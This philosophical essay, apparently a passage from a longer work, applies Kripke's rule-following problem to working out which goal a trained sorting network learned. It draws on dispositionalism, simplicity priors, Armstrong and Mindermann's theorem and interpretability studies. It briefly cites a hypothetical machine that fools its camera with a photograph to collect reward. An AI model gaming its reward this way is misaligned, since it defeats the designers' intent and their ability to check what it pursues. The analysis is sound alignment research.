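| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3], [1, 3] | 1 |
| 2 | [2, 2], [2, 2, 3], [3] | 2 |
| 3 | [2], [2, 3], [3] | 2 |
| 4 | [ ], [3], [3] | 3 |

The answer has to be [1, 2, 2, 3]. No other continuation is compatible with the condition.

With one more condition, a single example is enough. Suppose it also makes no difference whether we replace the items (say, by doubling every number) before or after applying the function. If the function returns each item exactly once, it must then either leave every list as it is or reverse every list. So if it turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it reverses every list, including one with a million items.

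This is a lot of information to get from one example, but it depends on knowing that the function satisfies the conditions. Some sensible functions don't, such as one that repeats the first item once, the second twice and the third three times. Its results depend on the items' positions, which filtering changes. Checking the condition on short lists doesn't show that it holds for long ones, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could question the symmetries themselves.

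The condition also fails the redescription test. To "quilter" a list is to filter it and then reverse the result if filtering took the list from more than two items to two or fewer. The quus-like function gives the same result whether we filter its input or quilter its output, but ordinary reversal does not. So we need a reason to care about filtering rather than quiltering.

Sometimes engineers have such a reason. In the factory, the relevant symmetry would be that a part's length doesn't affect the verdict. A camera that scales every part to the same size would guarantee this symmetry, so engineers wouldn't have to assume it as a general principle about goals. But the symmetry doesn't rule out H if the inspector is equally good at spotting cracks in long and short parts.

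### Is there a fact for simplicity to find?

Kripke rejects the appeal to simplicity for a reason unrelated to the choice of language. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about. Detectives who prefer the simpler account of a burglary assume that somebody broke in, and they use simplicity to make up for missing evidence. Kripke's sceptic grants us all the evidence and argues that no fact makes it true that a person meant plus. If the sceptic is right, it doesn't help that plus has a shorter description than quus, because the person meant neither.

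In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Crispin Wright observes that people know what they mean "effortlessly, non-inferentially", even though meaning something has no distinctive feeling and has implications for situations they have never considered. If people had to find out what they meant by looking for the simplest hypothesis about their own past use, they would have to review that use and compare the candidates, which nobody does before answering that 68 + 57 is 125.

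Wright's point is a good objection to using simplicity to explain how people know their own meanings, including how the designers know that they meant "cracked" and not "cround". It has little force against engineers who study a sorting machine from outside. They have no special access to the machine's goal, so they have to infer it from its behaviour and construction. There is nothing odd about preferring simple hypotheses in that kind of inference.

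Whether Kripke's objection matters depends on what the engineers want to know. If they want to predict what will happen to a cracked 60 cm part, there is a fact to predict whether or not the machine has a goal. C and C* are then hypotheses about future behaviour, and a simplicity prior can legitimately favour one of them if the engineers can defend their choice of language. They may be able to, because although V is a possible universal machine, nobody trained the sorting network on it. Which rules a network learns easily depends on its design and training procedure. Experiments can investigate this, and engineers who say "cround" would get the same results.

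If the engineers want to know what makes C the machine's goal, Kripke's objection applies in full. They could try to avoid it by defining the machine's goal as the shortest reading that fits what the machine has done. Simplicity would then be part of what it is to have a goal, as eligibility is for Lewis, rather than evidence of some further fact. But with the lengths above, the machine's goal would be H if we used U and C* if we used V, even though the machine was the same. Simplicity also wouldn't reliably pick out a sensible reading when several readings predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that a simplicity prior alone can't separate an agent's goals from its mistakes in pursuing them.

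Even for prediction, a well-chosen language may not favor the intended goal. If experiments show that U is a good model of what the network learns easily, the engineers can almost ignore C*, but they should also expect the network to learn H rather than C, at odds of 32 to 1. Ordinary parts won't change those odds, but a single part with a crack too fine for the inspector to see could overturn them.

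## Dispositions and the problem of telling goals from mistakes

So far we have treated the machine's verdicts on new parts as evidence about its goal. Dispositionalism is the view that having one goal and not another consists in how the machine would treat such parts.

A disposition is what a system would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, people who have never added 68 and 57 may still be disposed to answer 125, and a dispositionalist can offer this to Kripke's sceptic as the fact that makes them mean plus. The sorting machine has never seen a part as long as 57 cm, but it would presumably do something with one. If it would remove long cracked parts and keep long sound ones, its goal is not C*. What it would do with parts that have very fine cracks then decides between C and H.

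This view appeals to engineers because they can test the finished machine by putting long parts on the belt, and at first sight they don't need a ranking of properties or a choice of programming language.

Suppose the machine removes a sound 60 cm part. Its goal may be C*, in which case it has succeeded. Or its goal may be C, and it made a mistake because a shadow on the part looked like a crack. The simplest form of dispositionalism rules out the second possibility, because it identifies the machine's goal with whatever the machine would do.

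### Kripke's three objections

Kripke raised this difficulty about meaning, along with two others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the finitude, error and normativity problems.

The finitude problem is that nobody has dispositions for every sum, because some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. A person's dispositions therefore fit both plus and the sceptic's revised quus, which differs from plus only for these numbers. Boghossian (1989) notes in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that the same problem arises outside arithmetic. "Horse" applies to any horses there may be on Alpha Centauri, but nobody could survive the trip there to call them horses. A person's dispositions might therefore fit "nearby horse" just as well.

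The error problem is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith is trying to add and getting it wrong, but Smith's dispositions perfectly fit another function, addition without carrying, for which 28 is correct. Boghossian's example is someone who would call a horsey-looking cow a horse on a dark night. If "horse" means whatever this person would apply it to, it means "horse or cow", and calling the cow a horse is not a mistake.

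The normativity problem is that dispositions concern what people will do, while meaning concerns what they should do. Someone who means plus should answer 125 even if tiredness would make them answer 115. Kripke concludes that the relation between meaning and future action "is normative, not descriptive".

It isn't obvious that all three problems apply to machines. Reiland (2024) argues in *Rule-Following II* that the normativity problem is mainly about language. People usually speak intentionally, so an account of what a word means has to explain how the meaning guides speakers and makes their use of the word reasonable from their own point of view. Dispositions don't seem able to explain that. But a mind's most basic way of representing things can't be an intentional act, because acting intentionally already requires representing things. Reiland therefore holds that the finitude and error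 problems still apply to mental content, but the demand for guidance doesn't.

The sorting machine's goal seems closer to mental content than to language, since nobody expects the machine to justify its choices to itself. Here, "should" means only that a goal has to divide outcomes into successes and failures. An account that solved the error problem would probably meet this requirement too.

### Finite adders and endless sums

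Simon Blackburn replied to the finitude problem by pointing out that ordinary dispositions have no limit either. A glass could break at endlessly many places and times. It is even disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone got it there. Perhaps people are disposed to add huge numbers in the same extended sense.

Boghossian gave this idea some support in 1989. Physicists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything else that would be true if such gases existed, so we might accept a claim about an idealised adder in the same way. But he warned that some idealisations are illegitimate. A tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster.

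The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that by 2015 he had decided the idealised adder was illegitimate too. The glass could break on Alpha Centauri without any change to its structure, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With a brain like that, almost anyone could beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean they have the potential to become world champion.

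Jared Warren has proposed a way to cover huge sums without enlarging anyone's brain. It uses three kinds of disposition, which Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains as follows:

- Simple: asked for 2 + 3, a person answers 5 straight away.
- Complex: asked for 1,091 + 2,906, the person works through the columns and answers 3,997.
- Composite: the numbers are too long for the person to finish, but for each step there is a disposition to do that step correctly, and the results of all the steps would make up the sum.

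Each step involves two digits and possibly a carried 1, so there are only 200 different steps. Someone disposed to get all 200 right has a composite disposition for every sum, however long. Guardo considers this a promising answer to the finitude problem but doubts that it can support a theory of meaning.

### Masks and mistakes

C. B. Martin and John Heil offer a reply that would cover errors as well as finitude. A disposition can be present but fail to show because something interferes. For example, a fire may be disposed to burn down a house even though steel plates would drop around the fireplace before it could spread. Philosophers call the plates a mask. A sprinkler that put the fire out would instead be a fink, because it would remove the disposition. On this view, someone who slips because of a loud noise was still disposed to give the right answer, but the noise masked the disposition.

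Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, accept that this may work for noises, but deny that it works for limits that are a permanent part of the person. Their example is a uranium pile large enough to melt down, with a safety mechanism that would drop boron rods into it first. The pile alone is disposed to melt down, but the pile, rods and mechanism taken together as one object are not. A poor memory and a limited lifespan belong to the adder just as the mechanism belongs to the larger object, so a person with these limits isn't disposed to add huge numbers.

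It therefore matters which object has the goal. Suppose a fault in the factory's camera adds a dark line to every picture of a long part, so the machine removes all long parts, cracked or sound. The network would keep the sound ones if it got accurate pictures, so we could say that its goal is C and that the camera causes its mistakes. But the fault is a permanent part of the whole machine, which is disposed to remove both cracked parts and long ones. Whether removing a sound 60 cm part is a mistake then depends on whether we include the camera in the object that has the goal.

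Handfield and Bird question the claim that a pocket calculator's processor follows the rule for addition, while its memory and ten-digit display only limit what it can do. They argue that without any memory the processor may do little more than add single digits, which doesn't look much like adding long numbers. And even if the processor did add, we would need a reason why the processor alone, rather than the processor with its memory, determines which rule the calculator follows. They call this the privileging problem. They don't claim it is insoluble, and suggest that an evolutionary account of biological function might help.

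### Normal conditions

A dispositionalist can allow for mistakes by counting only some dispositions toward meaning. Boghossian points out that the dispositionalist must then specify which ones count without using the notions of meaning or intention, which the theory is supposed to explain. So the factory's engineers can't define the machine's goal as what it would do when it pursues its goal successfully.

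Warren's proposal is the most developed attempt. He says that "+" means plus for someone who has a general and stable disposition to answer with the sum in normal conditions:

- General: the person gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of these situations.
- Stable: as they check their answer again and again, the proportion of other answers approaches zero.
- Normal: nothing inside or outside the person interferes with how their mind functions.

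This accounts for the mistakes people make when they add while drunk or exhausted. It also seems to avoid circularity, because Warren can explain interference in terms of the conditions in which human minds evolved. For example, oxygen affects how people think, but it doesn't count as interference because our ancestors evolved with it.

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, argues that the conditions still allow deviant functions. One such function works like quus on a person's prime-numbered attempts at a sum (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and like plus on the rest. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, falling from 25% of the first hundred numbers to under 8% of the first million. Someone who always answers 125 therefore conflicts with this function in a proportion of attempts that approaches zero, which is all that stability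 requires. Warren could reply that plus fits every attempt, but requiring a perfect fit would leave no room for occasional slips.

Systematic mistakes are even harder for Warren's account to handle. Smith forgets to carry even when sober and well rested, so the account implies that Smith's "+" stands for addition without carrying. Berg describes someone who calls both elms and beeches "elms", but agrees that they are different trees and that the word applies to only one of them. This person seems to be making a mistake, yet the account implies that by "elm" they mean "elm or beech". It likewise implies that a machine that removed deeply scratched parts as well as cracked ones, in perfect light, would have the goal of removing both.

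Berg thinks that dispositionalists like Warren should explain what makes an answer an error in the first place, instead of looking for conditions in which errors are rare. Warren can explain why occasional slips are errors, since they depart from what the person almost always does, but he has no explanation of what makes Smith's answers errors.

We could also ask what a system would do with better information. If the machine would keep the sound 60 cm part once another lamp removed the shadow, its original verdict looks like a mistake. Johnson and Nado defend a similar account of meaning, on which only answers given with all the relevant information count. Berg objects that this seems to presuppose meaning. The factory example supports this objection, because an X-ray picture is relevant if the machine's goal is to remove cracked parts, but not if its goal is to remove what the inspector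 would call cracked, unless the inspector will see the X-ray too.

### The privilege argument

Guardo argues that even if Warren's conditions picked out exactly the dispositions that fit plus, this would not be enough. A sober person is disposed to answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57 while sober, but may also be disposed to answer 5 if asked after being given LSD. The person has both dispositions now, while sober. A dispositionalist has to explain why the first determines what "+" means and the second doesn't.

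Guardo regards this as an ordinary demand on a theory that reduces one thing to another. Neuroscientists who identify stored general knowledge with facts about the neocortex can explain why that part of the brain matters, and they support the claim with brain scans and studies of injured patients. Dispositionalists need a comparable explanation of why their chosen dispositions matter. Guardo examines three possible answers.

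Choosing certain dispositions because they give the right answers is circular. The right answer to "68 + 57" is 125 only if "+" means plus, which is what the dispositions were supposed to explain.

Another reply appeals to what people would do under ideal conditions, but it faces a dilemma. If we imagine a bigger brain, we are no longer describing a disposition that the person has. A diamond cup would break if it were given the structure of ordinary glass, but that doesn't make it fragile. If we leave the brain alone and imagine only a long life and plenty of paper, people like Smith will keep making the same mistakes. Some other idealisation might avoid both problems, but if we chose it because it makes people add correctly, we would be arguing in a circle again.

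The last answer appeals to the standard conditions in which people actually use words. This is less artificial, but it needs Warren's composite dispositions to cover huge sums. Guardo compares having a composite disposition to having bought the bricks for a house. Someone may have all the small dispositions needed for a correct answer, and also a real disposition to get confused halfway and give a wrong one. It is unclear why the small dispositions should count for more than the disposition to give the wrong answer.

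For a trained machine, we could also count only its dispositions in conditions like those in training, but this doesn't by itself decide between C and C*. This restriction is similar to the appeal to evolution, and it would explain why a dirty lens doesn't change the machine's goal. Every part in training, though, was shorter than 57 cm. If normal conditions must resemble training in every respect, what the machine would do with long parts doesn't count, and C and C* are tied again. If they must resemble training in lighting but not in length, we need a reason to treat the two differently. The designers could supply one, since they wanted the machine to handle long parts and never wanted it to work with a dirty lens. But then we would be using the intended goal to work out the learned goal, when the two may differ.

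Engineers who only want predictions can ignore the privilege argument, because they care about what the machine will do with a dirty lens as well as a clean one. The argument matters more if they plan to improve the machine. A better camera should help a machine with goal C make fewer mistakes about long parts, but it would help a machine with goal C* remove sound long parts more reliably.

### A fixed output for every input

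Most of the debate about finitude concerns people, who get tired and die. Neural networks are different. Consider a language model that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and can take in 1,000 at a time, the number of possible full-length inputs is

50,000<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>4,699</sup>

Shorter inputs add only about 0.002% to this number. After training, the network's parameters, also called weights, stay fixed. If the model also always chooses the token with the highest score, each input leads to exactly one output. (Rounding differences between chips can spoil this, but engineers can prevent them.)

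Nobody could check all these outputs. A computer testing a billion inputs a second since the big bang would have tested fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>. But Kripke's sceptic grants us every fact about the system, including those nobody could find out in practice. There is a fact about what the model would do for each input it can receive, and we don't need to imagine a bigger brain or a longer life to make this true.

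A small part of the finitude problem remains. If each token holds at most three digits, two numbers of 3,000 digits won't fit into 1,000 tokens, so the model has no disposition to add them. The engineers could extend the model to take longer inputs, but there may be several ways to do this, which might lead to different answers. This hardly matters for the sorting machine as long as every part the factory could make fits into a picture.

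The network's fixed outputs also rule out some strange behaviour that no training set could. If the sorting network has no clock and its weights are fixed, it will give the same output for the same picture next year as it does today, so it won't switch to removing sound parts next March. But the sceptic can still claim that its goal is to switch next March, and that it will fail at this goal every day from then on.

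The error problem therefore remains, and in one way it is worse for networks than for people. Nearly all of the 10<sup>4,699</sup> inputs are gibberish, so if every disposition counted equally, the model's responses to random strings of tokens would far outweigh its responses to sentences. A dispositionalist therefore has to say which inputs are normal for a network, and that choice is open to the privilege argument. For example, a network that labels an altered picture of a panda a gibbon has a disposition to do so, just as it has dispositions to label other pictures correctly, so the dispositions alone don't justify excluding the altered picture.

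### Any goal fits any behaviour

The sceptic's claim about next March is an instance of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, were interested in machines that infer what people want from what they do. People are often irrational, so such a machine has to work out two things at once:

- a reward function R, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to each possible action in each situation, and represents what the person wants;
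- a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, meaning a choice of action for every situation, and represents how well or badly the person pursues what they want.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes the pair (p, R) compatible with π. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π.

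We can work this out for the sorting machine, with only four kinds of part. Suppose it removes all long parts, and removes short parts only if they are cracked. The table shows the reward that each of four reward functions gives the machine's action on each kind of part. The other available action would get 1 wherever the table has a 0, and 0 everywhere else.

| Part | Machine's action | C | C* | R<sub>π</sub> | −R<sub>π</sub> |
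| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| short, cracked | remove | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| short, sound | keep | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| long, cracked | remove | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| long, sound | remove | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All of these pairs are compatible with the machine's behaviour:

- The goal is C, and the planner seeks the highest reward but takes every long part for a cracked one.
- The goal is C*, and the planner seeks the highest reward but takes every long part for a sound one.
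- The goal is R<sub>π</sub>, which rewards whatever the machine in fact does, and the planner never makes a mistake.
- The goal is −R<sub>π</sub>, which penalises whatever the machine in fact does, and the planner always chooses the worst action.
- The machine wants nothing, since its reward is always 0, and the planner produces this behaviour anyway.

C and C* each require one kind of mistake, so even complete knowledge of what the machine would do would not favour either one. The last three pairs are degenerate, meaning they fit for trivial reasons and would fit any behaviour.

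Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the pair with the shortest description doesn't solve the problem. Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A degenerate pair consists of that program plus a short instruction, such as "reward whatever this program does", so it is always close to the minimum length. They expect the reasonable pair to be longer because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes. Any pair (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R), which reverses both the goal and the way it is pursued. The counterpart produces the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, if at all.

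This part of the argument is less formal than the proof that any goal fits, and like other appeals to simplicity, it depends on the choice of language.

Mistaking a degenerate pair for the right one could have serious consequences. Suppose an assistant has to help a person without knowing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

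Critics have replied that the argument proves too much. Physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and this split has degenerate rivals too. The initial conditions could contain the entire history, with laws that do nothing, or the universe could start out empty, with a law that lists every later event. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

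The critics also question whether the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones. A pair can contain more information than a policy and still be the shortest way to produce it. "Remove cracked parts" is much shorter than a list of verdicts on billions of pictures. If the machine works by combining a goal with a method for pursuing it, the shortest program for its behaviour may consist of just those two parts. R<sub>π</sub> would then have to include that program and something extra.

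It seems right that the degenerate pairs need not win. But this reply assumes that the machine has a goal and a planner as separate components, and many systems may not. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might have dozens of components, with no agreement about which are wants and which are flaws. Engineers could inspect a particular network's computation to investigate whether it has a separate goal and planner. The reply also gives the ordinary pair only a modest advantage over its twin (−p, −R). If the two negations take ten extra bits, a simplicity prior favours the ordinary pair by about a thousand to one, and a different programming language could reverse that.

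Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about goals or planners that observation alone can't justify. They think people already share such assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. An example would be Schwarz's principle that people generally don't want soup that turns into a kangaroo.

### Several routes to one goal

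In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) suggests building machines whose goals leave less room for interpretation. He starts from a well-known example in which a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it catches a metal ball. The frog made a mistake if it was after flies, but succeeded if it was after small dark moving things. Its behaviour fits both descriptions, and Petersen is inclined to agree with Daniel Dennett that for so simple an animal there may be no fact about which is correct.

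Dennett also thinks that this indeterminacy shrinks as a system becomes more sophisticated. Suppose the frog snapped only when an infrared sensor also responded. We could no longer say that it was after small dark things, because it would ignore cold ones. Good hearing, a sense of smell and a memory for past catches would rule out more descriptions. If the frog also moved to another pond when it kept catching metal balls, it would be much more plausible to say that it wanted flies.

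Petersen applies this to rewards. If engineers reward a machine for making paperclips whenever its camera shows a large pile of them, the machine might tape a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera. It would then be unclear whether the machine had cheated or had wanted such images all along. If the reward also depends on the feel of wire passing through the machine and the tinkling of paperclips landing on the pile, making paperclips is a much better candidate for what all these rewards have in common. Petersen calls an agent of this kind "miktotelic", from the Greek for a blended goal, and proposes that it should learn by looking for the goal that makes the best overall sense of its rewards and beliefs.

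The factory's engineers could use the same method by giving the machine an X-ray scanner and a microphone that records how each part rings when tapped, and by basing its reward on a laboratory's stress tests as well as the inspector's labels. If the machine learned to satisfy both sources of reward, H would no longer explain its behaviour very well. The extra sensors would also help to identify mistakes. If the camera seemed to show a crack and the machine then checked the X-ray, found nothing and kept the part, it would have corrected the camera's error by its own standards.

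This doesn't refute the theorem, because the degenerate pairs fit the behaviour of a machine with many senses too. Petersen is in effect recommending a normative assumption, that we should prefer goals on which several routes converge. This is sensible, but it leaves the problem of goals made up of the routes themselves. The machine's goal might be to do whatever earns the inspector's approval and good laboratory results, rather than to remove cracked parts. Fred Dretske raised a similar worry about perception, that an animal with a fixed set of ways to detect flies might represent only that one or another of them has been triggered. He thought the ability to learn could help. If a machine started using a new ultrasonic sensor to find cracks without being rewarded for it, a list of its old sensors would no longer describe what it was responding to.

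Petersen sees human evolution as a partial success for his method. Natural selection gave people separate rewards for eating, having sex and caring for children, and enough people reproduce as a result. But he doesn't think reproduction is people's one true goal, and he notes that they have found ways to get the reward for sex without reproducing. Engineers would have to do at least as well as natural selection, which had far longer to work on the problem. They would still need some long parts, because if every part the machine sees, scans and taps is shorter than 57 cm, all its senses and rewards fit C* as well as they fit C.

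## Reading the goal off the system's internal workings

The engineers can also examine the machine's internal workings. To act on C*, the machine would need some mechanism that registers length and reverses its output for parts 57 cm or longer. A machine that acts on C needs no such mechanism. If the engineers search the network and find nothing that checks length, they seem to have a fact about the machine that favours C.

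This resembles Lewis's naive answer to Kripke, on which people intend to add unless something in them amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. Lewis needed objective naturalness to explain why adding counts as doing the same thing in every case. In a network, perhaps the wiring can explain it, since whether a signal about length reaches the output seems to be an engineering question rather than a metaphysical one.

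### Kripke on machines

Kripke anticipated a reply of this kind, that someone could build a machine that embodies the function they mean by "plus". He asked whether "machine" here means a program or a physical device. A program is a set of instructions, and the sceptic can reinterpret those as easily as the explanation about counting marbles. A physical device handles only finitely many numbers, and it can malfunction. Its wires may melt or its gears slip, so that it outputs 5 for 68 + 57. But this is a malfunction only because the designer wanted the device to add, not because of anything in the device itself. Another designer might have relied on the wires melting at that point, and for that designer the device would be working correctly.

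The sorting machine is a harder case because nobody wrote its program, and the goal it learned may not be the one the engineers intended. So we can't use the engineers' intentions to determine which of its operations are malfunctions.

None of this stops engineers from working out how a network operates, and with small networks researchers have done so in great detail.

### A recovered algorithm

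Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small network that does addition modulo 113. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and takes away 113 if the total is 113 or more, so Kripke's sum, 68 + 57, comes to 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and then worked out its method from its weights and internal states:

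1. The network places each number on a circle, by storing the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113 for a number a. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).
2. It combines the angles for a and b using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 only if c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the results for the five values of k and gives the answer with the highest total.

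If the five cosines have equal weight, then for 68 + 57 the answer 12 gets a score of 5, the answer 13 gets about −1.97, and the sceptic's answer of 5 gets about −0.43.

When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the real scores with the formula's reduced the error further. So the remaining 5% was apparently noise, and there is no sign of a special rule for large numbers.

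Inspecting the network's internal workings during training could also have revealed a coming improvement before its test scores did. The network soon got all the training pairs right by memorising them, but it did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 rounds of training, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The circular method had been growing stronger well before this rise, which came as training removed the memorised answers.

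A computer can also check this case completely by running all 12,769 pairs, but nobody can do that for every picture of a metal part. Networks that add correctly may also use different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that other researchers found a second algorithm for the same task, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" above, and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can change which circuit a network learns. An engineer who failed to find the clock in another network therefore could not conclude that it doesn't add.

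### Addition in language models

The clock fits Lewis's picture well because it treats large and small numbers alike, but larger networks may not fit it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models do arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to explain most of the model's performance on each operation. Most of these neurons follow a crude rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all answers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. Their small contributions together give 158 the highest score.

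Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy, which started at 95%, fell by an average of 29% on the problems where that rule applied. They acknowledge that they defined the types by patterns people can recognise, which may not be the patterns the network uses.

This model has many parts that check how large a number is, and a search for one that responds to numbers of 57 or more might well succeed. Yet the model answers most of these problems correctly. On the simplest version of the internal reply, a system adds only if nothing inside it changes course with the size of the numbers, so we would have to deny that this model adds. It seems better to say that it adds by doing different things with numbers of different sizes, in which case adding can't consist in the absence of such changes.

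A more recent finding looks closer to a single rule. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues traced addition in the related model Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, which handle plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours alike. This circuit may differ less from a collection of crude rules than it seems to, because it also divides into parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own.

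The paper treats the circuit as a reason to trust the model on new sums as long as the model keeps using it. That condition matters because a quus-like switch could sit outside the 28 neurons, in whatever determines whether the model uses them, and the circuit would then look ordinary. Barman and colleagues found that models' addition breaks down on numbers longer than those in training, so engineers have to examine more than the circuit that works.

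### Causal abstraction

To claim that a network runs a particular algorithm, researchers need a test. A widely used one is causal abstraction, which compares the effects of interfering with the network and with the algorithm. Take a simple algorithm for C, which works out one variable, "cracked or sound", and gives its verdict accordingly. The engineers choose a feature of the network's internal state that might correspond to this variable, and then they try swaps:

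1. They run the network on a picture of a cracked part and record the feature's value.
2. They run it on a picture of a sound part, but replace the feature's value with the recorded one.
3. They check whether the verdict changes to "remove", as it would if they made the same replacement in the algorithm.

If network and algorithm agree after every such swap, the feature plays the role that the algorithm gives to "cracked".

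Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to explain what it is for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm. One mapping, τ, translates the system's states into the algorithm's. Another, ω, translates interventions on the system into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers, the two routes must lead to the same place:

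τ(result of running the system after i) = result of running the algorithm after ω(i)

The account depends on which mappings we permit, and Goodman's symmetry returns if we permit too many. Suppose one group of neurons in the sorting network registers cracks, another registers length, and only the first affects the verdict. The pair "cround" and "long" carries the same information as the pair "cracked" and "long". So if we may regroup the network's states freely, the network also implements an algorithm that checks whether the part is cround, checks whether it is long, and reverses the first result if the part is long. The machine's behaviour still fits C, but on this description C is the goal that requires a length check.

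Some regrouping of neurons has to be allowed, so the original description is not better just because each of its variables has its own group. The engineers would have to alter both groups at once to change "long" while keeping "cround" fixed, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. When Geiger and others studied a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, they found no set of neurons that corresponded to "the first pair match". They found the variable only after rotating the space of neuron activations, which means measuring activity along new axes that each combine many neurons.

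### Rocks and random networks

Putnam and John Searle argued that on a naive account of computation, which lets us map physical states to program steps however we like, even a rock implements any program. As a rock warms in the sun, it passes through a series of physical states. If we map the first to "look at the part", the second to "crack found" and the third to "remove", the rock has run a sorting program on this account. David Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if its parts correspond to the program's parts and it would have passed through the right states if the input had been different. The rock fails the second condition, because it would have warmed up in the same way if the part had been sound.

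Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a similar problem affects causal abstraction, even though it tests what would happen under interventions. If we allow any one-to-one mapping of the network's states, however complicated, then a network implements every algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
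- Different inputs leave the network in different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched, in order, to the layers of the network.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, each input puts the network in a different state, so a complicated mapping can recover the input from the state and look up what the algorithm would do with it. Each output can be produced by some state, so the mapping can then select a state that gives the required result. The mapping carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinguishable.

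Their experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. In one task, a story introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and a language model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm being tested tracks the order of the names. With a flexible enough mapping, Sutter and colleagues got perfect agreement between this algorithm and language models whose weights were still random.

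The random models show that agreement alone is poor evidence. But when the researchers tested the flexible mappings on names that hadn't been used to fit them, agreement was low. A mapping that works only for familiar names has probably memorised them, so one sensible response is to require success on new inputs.

Another option is to permit only linear mappings, such as rotations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear mappings may magnify differences. The usual argument for linear mappings is that later layers of a network can easily read information in linear form. This argument is based on how networks work and doesn't assume that some properties are privileged. In the naming task, agreement under linear mappings also followed the model's real ability fairly closely during training. Geiger and colleagues mention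 that one could instead exclude strange mappings by appeal to naturalness, but they prefer to accept a permissive definition of implementation and ask which implementations help predict behaviour in new cases. They expect such predictions to succeed only when the mapping uses states native to how the system works.

Linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the "carry" step of two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a 1, so swapping in the "nothing to carry" state from 18 + 11 should lower the answer to 81. They found a linear mapping under which such swaps worked well. But when they deleted the two dimensions the mapping used, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Apparently one direction in the model's states separated sums with a carry from sums without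 one, a different direction moved the answer up or down by 10, and the mapping had tied the two together. They caution that models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model didn't use the feature the mapping found.

The same could happen in the factory. The network may carry information about length that it never uses. A mapping could link this information to whatever pushes the verdict towards "keep", and the engineers would then seem to have found the length check that C* requires.

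### If no length detector turns up

If the engineers find no such check after searching with only training pictures, they learn very little. An algorithm for C* has a variable for whether the part is long, and its value is "no" for all 10,000 training parts. Swapping this value between two short parts never changes anything, so C* passes the test whenever C does, however strict the rules for mappings are.

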